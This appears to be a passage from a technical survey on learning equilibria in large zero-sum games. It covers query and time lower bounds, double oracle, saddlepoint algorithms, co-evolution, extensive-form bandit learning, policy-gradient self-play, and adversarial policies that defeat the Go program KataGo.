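A simple search shows where the square root comes from. Pick √K strings at random, and there is about a 63% chance that at least one is among the √K highest-scoring strings. If so, a search that starts from the best of them and repeatedly asks for a best response reaches the highest-scoring string in at most about √K steps. For arbitrary games, Hazan and Koren give an algorithm that finds an ε-equilibrium in about √K/ε² steps, up to logarithmic factors.

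At n = 40, K is about 1.1 trillion and √K is about a million. At a million steps per second, K steps take about 13 days and √K steps take about one second. But √K still grows exponentially in n, so the oracle only doubles the number of bits that can be handled in a given time. These figures also omit logarithmic factors. At n = 40, (log K)³ is 64,000, which reduces the proven lower bound to about 16 steps, ignoring constants. For a single learner to achieve low regret against an adversary, Hazan and Koren prove a sharper lower bound of √K/4, or about 262,000 steps.

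### Running time and rounds

These results count total computing time, which can differ greatly from the number of rounds. A player who sees what every strategy would have earned can use exponential weighting and reach regret ε per round after about ln K/ε² rounds. At n = 40 and ε = 0.1, this is about 2,800 rounds, but the player must update a trillion weights in each. Hazan and Koren's algorithm needs about 100 million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, but each round takes very little time.

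A lower bound on time therefore does not automatically give a lower bound on the number of rounds. Under bandit feedback, the hidden row does give one, because computing between rounds cannot reveal an entry that nobody has played. The √K bound applies to a more powerful learner, which can look up any payoff and call the oracle. It shows that a fast best-response routine alone would not make all large games easy.

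### The double oracle algorithm

The double oracle algorithm, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, is a popular way to use best responses. It keeps a short list of pure strategies for each player.

1. Start each list with one pure strategy.
2. Solve the small game in which the players may use only the strategies on their lists.
3. For each player, find a best response in the full game to the opponent's equilibrium strategy in the small game.
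4. If neither player gains by switching to its best response, stop. Otherwise add the best responses to the lists and go back to step 2.

The algorithm eventually stops at an equilibrium, because each iteration adds a new strategy to at least one list. Zhang and Sandholm note that it usually converges quickly in practice. Variants have needed only tens or hundreds of iterations to find strong strategies in games too large to enumerate, and researchers have applied them to Barrage Stratego and StarCraft.

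The algorithm is much slower in the worst case. In Zhang and Sandholm's original version of BIGGERNUMBER, winning by exactly one gives a payoff of 2. If both lists start with the number 5, the best response is 6. In the small game with 5 and 6, both players choose 6, so the next best response is 7. The highest number on either list never rises by more than one per iteration. With random starting numbers, the higher of the two is on average about two thirds of the way up, so the algorithm needs about K/3 iterations, or 350,000 at n = 20. Even an approximate equilibrium takes just as long, because a player can gain 2 by overbidding until the algorithm reaches the highest number.

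This game has only one best response at each step, so tie-breaking doesn't matter. Without the bonus, it does, because every number above the opponent's is an equally good reply. Zhang and Sandholm show that BIGGERNUMBER can still take up to 2^n − 1 iterations, but only if the best-response routine always returns the next number up, which is the least helpful reply. A routine that returns the highest winning number would reach all-ones immediately. One that picks a winning number at random would cut the remaining distance by at least half on average and need a number of iterations proportional to n.

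DIAGONAL does not have this weakness. A string can only beat another if it has more 1-bits, so each iteration raises the highest number of 1-bits on at least one player's list. The algorithm therefore finishes within about 2n iterations, however it breaks ties.

The table lists these bounds with two others from the same paper. All four games can take a number of iterations of order 2^n.

| Game | Pure strategies each player uses at equilibrium | Choices that must be the worst possible | Accuracy at which the bound applies |
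|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing an n-bit string | 2^n | None | Only nearly exact equilibria |
| Bigger number, with bonus | 1 | None, if the start is random | Constant |
| BIGGERNUMBER | 1 | Best responses | Constant |
| One of n one-bit games, picked at random | 2 | Start, small-game equilibria and best responses | Finer than 2/n |

In the guessing game, the algorithm finds an ε-equilibrium after only about 1/ε iterations, whatever n is. The bound for the one-bit games depends on the algorithm adding best responses that don't improve a player's payoff. Zhang and Sandholm point out that this bound fails if the algorithm adds only strategies that improve the player's payoff by some minimum amount. The bounds for the two bigger-number games still hold under this change.

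### Finding a pure equilibrium by looking up payoffs

A program without a best-response oracle can still find a pure equilibrium efficiently if the equilibrium is strict, meaning that no other entry in its row or column ties with it. Confirming the equilibrium requires reading that whole row and column, or 2K − 1 entries. Two teams showed in 1991 that order K lookups are also enough to find it, but their algorithms needed about K log K computing time. *An Optimal Randomized Algorithm for Finding the Saddlepoint* (Dallant, Haagensen and colleagues, 2024) reduced the time to order K using random sampling, and *An optimal deterministic algorithm for finding a strict saddlepoint* (Dallant, 2026) did so without randomness.

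The basic step is short. Suppose all entries are different, which the algorithm can arrange by using an entry's position to break ties.

1. Read the K entries on the diagonal and let s be their median.
2. Walk through the matrix from the top-left corner. Move right if the current entry is above s, and down otherwise.
3. If the walk leaves through the right edge, it has found an entry above s in every column. The equilibrium payoff is the largest in its column, so it must be above s. It is also the smallest in its row, so the algorithm can delete every row whose diagonal entry is s or less.
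4. If the walk leaves through the bottom, it has found an entry of s or less in every row. The equilibrium payoff is then at most s, and the algorithm can delete every column whose diagonal entry is above s.

This step takes at most about 3K lookups and removes about half the rows or half the columns. If the algorithm kept removing only rows, the matrix would become short and wide, and each further step would still take about K lookups. Dallant solves this by adding a step that removes a fixed fraction of the longer side. Both sides then shrink geometrically, so the total number of lookups is of order K. Finally, the algorithm checks its candidate against the original matrix, because deleting rows and columns can create a false equilibrium.

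If the equilibrium may be tied with other entries in its row or column, the number of lookups needed rises to order K². Dallant and colleagues prove this for randomised algorithms. Their matrix, transposed here so that the row player maximizes, is all zeros except for a 2 in one random row of each column. In one random column, the 2 is replaced by 1 or −1. If the replacement is −1, the column player can choose that column and never lose more than 0, and the game has a pure equilibrium with value 0. If it is 1, there is almost never a pure equilibrium. Only the altered entry distinguishes the two cases, and it could be in any of the K columns. Finding the nonzero entry in a single column takes about K/2 lookups on average.

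Part of the difficulty is deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists. If one is known to exist, the method in *Finding the saddlepoint faster than sorting* (2023) computes its payoff in only slightly more than order K time, even with ties.

### What this means for BIGGERNUMBER and DIAGONAL

In Lin's versions of both games, the all-ones equilibrium is strict, so on the order of K lookups are enough. The original DIAGONAL, in which the first player wins ties, has no strict equilibrium, so that guarantee does not apply to it. The K² bound comes from a different matrix, so it does not show that the original DIAGONAL needs K² lookups.

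In Lin's versions, a program that controls both players can use an even simpler method, a knockout tournament. It plays two strings against each other, keeps the winner (or either one after a draw), and continues until one string is left. All-ones beats every other string, so it is the one left after K − 1 matches. The program needs to know only that some string beats all the others, not the rules of the game. The method would fail in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where no move beats all the others.

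With Lin's noise, the program has to repeat each match. At n = 7 there are 127 matches, and playing each 23 times takes 2,921 rounds. The average of 23 payoffs has a standard error of about 0.21, so the chance that all-ones appears to lose a given match is less than one in a million. COEBL's 3,000 rounds could therefore have provided enough information to find the equilibrium, even in the largest games tested. COEBL fails in those games because of how it explores and because neither player can choose the other's move, not because of a limit that applies to every algorithm.

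For larger n, a limit applies to every algorithm. Suppose we shuffle the labels of the strings at random. In T rounds, a program can try at most 2T different strings, and it can't infer from their results which untried label is all-ones. Its chance of having tried the all-ones string is therefore at most 2T/K, which is 0.6% for n = 20 and 3,000 rounds. A two-thirds chance of success takes about K/3 rounds.

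Exp3, Tsallis-INF and COEBL all treat strings as labels without internal structure, so shuffling makes no difference to them and the limit also applies to them in the unshuffled games. Tsallis-INF already identifies the equilibrium in order K rounds, so no method of this kind can improve on that growth rate. It may still be possible to reduce the constant a lot, since the explicit guarantee is 16,384 · K rounds. For large n, the limitation that Lin saw in existing algorithms therefore applies to every algorithm that ignores the bits.

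### Worst cases and particular games

A lower bound of this kind means that for every algorithm there is some matrix on which it is slow, not that every large matrix is hard. Finding the hidden row takes K/3 lookups only because it could be anywhere. A player who knew it was among the first ten rows would need at most ten. Fewer lookups can also be enough when a game's rules link the payoffs of different strategies, since one payoff can then rule out many strategies.

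Restricting the opponent can also remove much of the difficulty. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (Block, Dagan and colleagues, 2022) studies learners with an optimisation oracle similar to the one in Hazan and Koren's model. The adversary has to spread its choices out, so if it has K options, for example, none may have a probability above 1/(σK), where σ is between 1/K and 1. The paper's lower bound on computing time grows as 1/√σ. At σ = 1/K the adversary can do anything, and the bound is √K again. At σ = 1/1,000 this term is about 32, however large K is. BIGGERNUMBER and DIAGONAL do not meet this condition for large K, because a player at equilibrium puts all its probability on a single string.

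## Large games whose strategies have structure

A learner can avoid the lower bounds of order K if it knows in advance how the payoffs of different strategies are linked. Strategies made of n smaller parts, such as bits or moves, often have such links, and the number of rounds needed may then grow with n instead of 2^n.

### Grouping the strings in DIAGONAL

In DIAGONAL, strings with the same number of 1-bits are interchangeable. A player who knows this can choose a number from 0 to n and play any string with that many 1-bits. This leaves n + 1 options, so at n = 7 the player chooses among 8 instead of 128. The player doesn't need to know whether it is better to have many 1-bits or few.

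In the smaller game the higher number wins and equal numbers draw, so DIAGONAL with n = 7 becomes BIGGERNUMBER with eight numbers. This is the n = 3 game in which Lin found that COEBL reached equilibrium within 3,000 rounds. COEBL failed in DIAGONAL at n = 7 when each of the 128 strings had its own row and column. DIAGONAL with n = 15 has 32,768 strings but only 16 classes, so it becomes BIGGERNUMBER with n = 4, where COEBL also converged. The same algorithm can therefore succeed or fail in the same number of rounds depending on whether the user lists every string or only the classes.

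Grouping the strings into classes also lowers the number of rounds in the guarantees. At n = 20, the bound on how long two copies of Tsallis-INF take to identify the equilibrium falls from 17 billion rounds for the separate strings to about 344,000 for the 21 classes.

BIGGERNUMBER has no such classes, because every string has its own rank. In both BIGGERNUMBER and DIAGONAL, though, changing any 0 to a 1 gives a string that beats the original. A program that controls both players can start with any string and go through the bits one at a time, playing the version with a 1 against the version with a 0 and keeping the winner. This finds all-ones after n matches. With Lin's noise and 23 rounds per match, it takes 161 rounds at n = 7 and 460 at n = 20. The knockout tournament, which doesn't use this structure, takes 2,921 and about 24 million rounds respectively.

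### Competitive co-evolution

Lehre and Lin analysed an algorithm, the (1,λ)-CoEA, that searches bit strings in roughly this way but doesn't go through the bits in order. They used their original, noise-free game of designs and tests, in which the payoff is 1 if the design has at least as many 1-bits as the test and 0 otherwise. The algorithm keeps one design and one test and updates them in turn.

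1. Make λ copies of the current design, flipping each bit of each copy with probability χ/n.
2. Play every copy against the current test.
3. Keep a copy with the highest payoff, choosing at random among ties, and discard the old design.
4. Do the same for the test, which scores when the design fails.

Suppose n is 100, the design has 41 ones and the test has 43. With χ = 0.6, about 4% of the copies gain at least two ones and pass the test. If λ is 1,000, that is about 40 copies, and the algorithm keeps one of them. The test then has to overtake the new design, so the two strings push each other towards all-ones.

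This works only while the two strings stay close together. If the design gets 20 bits ahead, practically no copy of the test can beat it, so all the copies score the same and the algorithm picks one at random. The test then drifts towards having half its bits equal to 1, like a random string. Researchers on co-evolution call this disengagement. A large λ helps prevent it, because some copies will then almost always overtake the opponent, most of them only slightly.

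Lehre and Lin prove that the expected number of payoff evaluations is at most 24(2 − δ)λn for a δ-approximation, meaning that the two strings together lack fewer than δn 1-bits. The theorem requires a constant χ between 0 and 1, a start from all-zeros with regular restarts, and

λ ≥ (264(2 − δ)n)^(4/(1 − χ))

For a fixed χ this bound is polynomial in n, but it is enormous. Even if the exponent were as low as 4, the bound for δ = 0.1 would exceed 2^n until n was above 70. The algorithm did far better in experiments. With λ = n and χ = 0.6, Lehre and Lin ran it from random starting strings, 100 times at each of ten sizes from n = 100 to n = 1,000, where K has 302 digits. They compare the average running time with the curve 6λn, which is 6 million evaluations at n = 1,000.

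A δ-approximation is a much weaker result than a small duality gap. A design that lacks even one 1-bit fails the all-ones test, so its user could lose every round to an informed opponent. The duality gap is then 1, the largest possible in this game, even if 99% of the bits are correct. The theorem also covers only the first time the algorithm finds a δ-approximate pair and doesn't guarantee that it stays there. The result is therefore closer to best-iterate than to last-iterate convergence, with distance from equilibrium measured in bits.

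Lehre and Lin also prove that a standard evolutionary algorithm almost always needs exponential time to get within a total of εn bits of the equilibrium, for any ε below 1/4. The algorithm treats the design and the test as one string of 2n bits and maximizes the payoff. Every pair in which the design passes has the same payoff of 1, so selection among these pairs does not favour all-ones. This shows that the two strings need opposing goals, but it is not a comparison with bandit algorithms. Lehre's earlier *Runtime Analysis of Competitive co-Evolutionary Algorithms for Maximin Optimisation* (2022) studied co-evolution in a different game on bit strings, assuming that players cannot explore all their strategies.

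The co-evolutionary algorithm gains its advantage from searching near its current string. With χ = 0.6, about 88% of copies differ from the original in at most one bit, and in DIAGONAL such copies have nearly the same rank as the original. A tabular bandit keeps a separate record for each string, so playing 1111 gives it no information about 1110. If the strings' labels were shuffled, the co-evolutionary algorithm would lose this advantage and face the same limit of order K as the bandit.

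### Games played as a sequence of moves

A strategy for a card game specifies what to do with each hand after each sequence of bets. Kuhn poker, a standard miniature version of poker, uses a deck of three cards. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card. The first player checks or bets one chip. If the first player checks, the second may check or bet. A player who faces a bet folds or calls.

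With each card, the first player needs an opening move and a reply in case the opponent bets after a check, which makes 6 decision points. The second player also has 6, because it needs a response to a check and a response to a bet with each card. Every decision has two options, so each player has 2⁶ = 64 pure strategies, and the payoff matrix has 4,096 cells.

A learner can instead use the sequence form, which keeps 12 numbers, one for each option at each decision point. The number for "check with the queen, then call" is the probability of checking with the queen times the probability of calling after that. Against a fixed opponent, the expected payoff is linear in these numbers, so the usual regret methods apply to a list of 12 numbers instead of 64. The learner also gets more information from each hand, because the result counts towards every pure strategy that would have made the same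 moves. If the first player bets with the king, for example, the result counts towards 32 of the 64 pure strategies.

Bai, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information*, turned this into a bandit algorithm whose number of rounds is nearly optimal. After each game, a player knows only its own observations, moves and payoffs. If the two players have X and Y decision points with A and B options at each, and a game lasts H steps, their average strategies have a duality gap of at most ε after about

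H³ · (XA + YB)/ε²

games, with high probability and ignoring logarithms. The best earlier bound grew with X² and Y². Bai and colleagues also prove that every algorithm needs at least order (XA + YB)/ε² games in the worst case, so the dependence on X and Y cannot improve.

The Balanced OMD algorithm estimates losses much as Exp3-IX does, but uses the probability that the player's own moves lead to each decision point. Some moves lead to many more later decisions than others, so the algorithm scales its estimates and step sizes using a reference strategy that weights moves in proportion to the number of decision points they lead to. A move with 90 later decision points gets nine times the weight of one with 10. To calculate these weights, the player must know the shape of its own decision tree, but not the payoffs or the probabilities of the cards.

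In *Adapting to game trees in zero-sum imperfect information games* (2022), Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues reduced the factor of H³ to H when the player knows the tree, which matches their lower bound. They also gave an algorithm that learns the tree during play and needs a factor of H². The table applies the bounds to their three test games at ε = 0.1, omitting constants, logarithms and powers of H.

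| Game | Options per player, over all decision points | Pure strategies K | Games needed, using decision points | Games needed, using K/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 12 | 64 | 2,400 | 6,400 |
| Leduc poker | 1,092 | more than 10¹⁶⁰ | 218,400 | more than 10¹⁶² |
| Liar's dice | 24,570 | about 10²⁷⁰⁰ | 4.9 million | about 10²⁷⁰² |

When Fiegel and colleagues tuned the learning rates for each game, four algorithms with very different guarantees performed similarly in experiments. The learning rates from the theory were too conservative for the algorithms to do much better than the worst-case bounds. The upper bounds are therefore a poor guide to which algorithm is fastest in a particular game.

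Splitting a strategy into moves does not always help. Suppose the players of BIGGERNUMBER choose their bits one at a time and remember the earlier ones. Each possible beginning of a string is then a separate decision point. There are 2^n − 1 of these, so the bound is exponential again. Bai and colleagues use such a tree to prove their lower bound. The savings are large in poker because the cards and the opponent's bets determine which decisions come up. The player needs a plan for every case but carries out only a small part of it in each game.

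These guarantees apply to average strategies. The average must be taken in the sequence form, so that a strategy has more weight at decision points that its own moves make likely. Fiegel and colleagues left open whether the current strategies converge.

### Learning when similar moves have similar payoffs

If a shop changes a price by one cent, its profit usually changes very little. *No-Regret Learning in Unknown Games with Correlated Payoffs* (Sessa, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2019) uses this kind of regularity to estimate payoffs for moves that nobody has tried. The player must see the opponent's moves and needs a kernel, which is a formula for how similar any two cells of the payoff matrix are. A Gaussian process then uses past payoffs to estimate every cell, with a margin of error that is small near cells that have been played. Each round of the paper's algorithm, GP-MW, has four steps.

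1. Draw a move from the current mixed strategy.
2. Observe the opponent's move and a noisy payoff.
3. For each of the player's K moves, calculate an optimistic estimate of what it would have earned against the opponent's move.
4. Update all K weights exponentially, as if these estimates were observed payoffs.

With high probability, the external regret is at most of order

√(T log K) + γ_T · √T

compared with √(TK log K) for Exp3. If K = 2^n, log K is proportional to n. The quantity γ_T is the maximum information gain: the most that T noisy payoffs can reduce uncertainty about the matrix. It is small if a few payoffs largely determine the others.

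Without such links, the dependence on K returns through γ_T. If the kernel treats all cells as unrelated and the noise has variance 1, γ_T can be as large as ½K² · ln(1 + T/K²). For DIAGONAL at n = 7 and a million rounds, this is about 33,800. With a kernel that encodes the eight classes, 64 replaces K² in the formula, and γ_T is at most about 309.

A generic kernel may not help much with bit strings. For the squared-exponential kernel, Sessa and colleagues use a bound on γ_T of order (log T)^(d+1), where d is the number of coordinates that describe both players' moves. Two strings of n bits have 2n coordinates, so this bound is exponential in n. GP-MW also updates K weights in every round, so its computing time is exponential in n even when the number of rounds is small.

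The regret bound holds against any opponent, so if two copies play a zero-sum game and γ_T grows more slowly than √T, the frequencies of their moves approach equilibrium. The experiments by Sessa and colleagues did not test this. In one, they drew ten 30 × 30 matrices at random and ran each game for 200 rounds, fewer than the 900 cells in each matrix. GP-MW had lower regret than Exp3.P, but it was given the exact kernel that had generated the matrices, and both players received the same payoff, so the games were not zero-sum. In another, an algorithm recommended one of 1,682 films while an adversary chose which of 943 users would see it. GP-MW's average regret fell towards zero, while that of two deterministic methods did not.

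Computing time can be reduced further when payoffs are linear in each player's bits. The expected payoff then depends on a player's mixed strategy over 2^n strings only through n numbers, the probabilities that each bit is 1. These numbers form a point in an n-dimensional cube, one of the convex sets that Maiti and colleagues cover. Their last-iterate bound is polynomial in the dimension, and each update is fast if the player can quickly find the best point for a linear objective. The payoffs in DIAGONAL and BIGGERNUMBER are not linear in the bits, because the winner earns 1 however large the margin.

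### Self-play with neural networks

In still larger games, even a list of all decision points is too long, so researchers use neural networks that take a player's observations as input and output probabilities for the possible moves. Policy-gradient methods train a network by raising the probability of moves that did better than expected. Because the same network is used in all situations, training it on one situation also changes its play in others. The convergence proofs for bandit algorithms assume a separate number for each strategy or decision point, so they do not cover these networks.

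Many researchers expected simple policy-gradient self-play to fail in games with hidden information because the two players might cycle, as they do in rock-paper-scissors. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* by computing exact exploitability, which they define as half the duality gap. Their programs compute it in roughly 30 to 90 seconds for five games, including a larger liar's dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. The games have between 6 and 27 million information states (distinct situations as a player sees them).

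Rudolph and colleagues compared seven algorithms. For each algorithm and game, they tried 50 settings with three random seeds each, then ran the best five settings with ten new seeds, for a total of 7,000 runs of 10 million steps. Three generic policy-gradient methods had the lowest exploitability overall and performed about equally well. The more specialised methods, including one based on the double oracle algorithm, did not outperform them. The double oracle method did find an exact equilibrium in one version of Hex, but only with some settings and seeds.

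One of the successful methods, magnetic mirror descent, resembles the regularised bandit algorithms. In each situation, it chooses the new strategy π to maximize

expected value − α · KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π, current strategy)

where ρ is a fixed reference strategy, for example the uniform one. The α term rewards randomising, like entropy regularisation in the Exp3-IX variant, and the η term limits the size of each step. The other two methods have similar ingredients. Rudolph and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have found them weak because they used too little entropy regularisation or tuned them badly.

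These runs were shorter than worst-case theory suggests is necessary. Three of the five games have more than 10 million information states, so a learner with a separate entry for each state could not have visited them all in 10 million steps. Bai and colleagues' worst-case lower bound for ε = 0.1 is on the order of 600 million complete games even for the smallest of the five, though its constant is unspecified. The networks can do well with fewer because real games have regularities that the worst case lacks.

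Rudolph and colleagues stress that four of their five games are similar to each other and that other settings might favour other methods. In preliminary tests, exploitability was still falling after 10 million steps for all the algorithms, so the experiments compare progress at a fixed point in training and do not show where any method ends up. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) provide some theory for methods of this type in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*. They prove that a policy-gradient method in self-play comes close to the equilibrium of a regularised game in at least one iteration.

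### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so nobody can compute exploitability exactly, but training an opponent to beat a particular program gives a lower limit on that program's exploitability. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained such opponents against KataGo, a self-play program that was then the strongest publicly available Go program. The opponents won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and training them took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. A player at equilibrium who takes each colour equally often wins at least half its games on average against any opponent, counting draws as half.

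The adversaries were poor Go players and lost to human amateurs. The most effective one let KataGo build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captured it, because KataGo did not detect the threat in time. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

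Two copies of a strong player rarely create the positions that expose KataGo's weakness, so self-play provides little data about them. This is a more likely cause than the circling seen in rock-paper-scissors, because Go has no hidden information or simultaneous moves and optimal play therefore requires no randomising. Matrix-UCB has a similar weakness in cells of the payoff matrix that neither copy visits. The adversary beat KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. Wang and colleagues note a common expectation that strong players of real games would be free of such loops, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

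KataGo is also much further from a bandit algorithm than the policy-gradient methods are. It knows the rules, sees the whole board, searches through possible continuations, and trains its network to imitate the results of that search. Bandit players have none of these advantages, but algorithms such as Exp3, unlike KataGo, have a regret bound against every opponent, including one trained to exploit them.

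*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to repair the weakness: training on hand-made examples of the dangerous positions, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different network architecture. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all of them, mostly with other versions of the ring attack.
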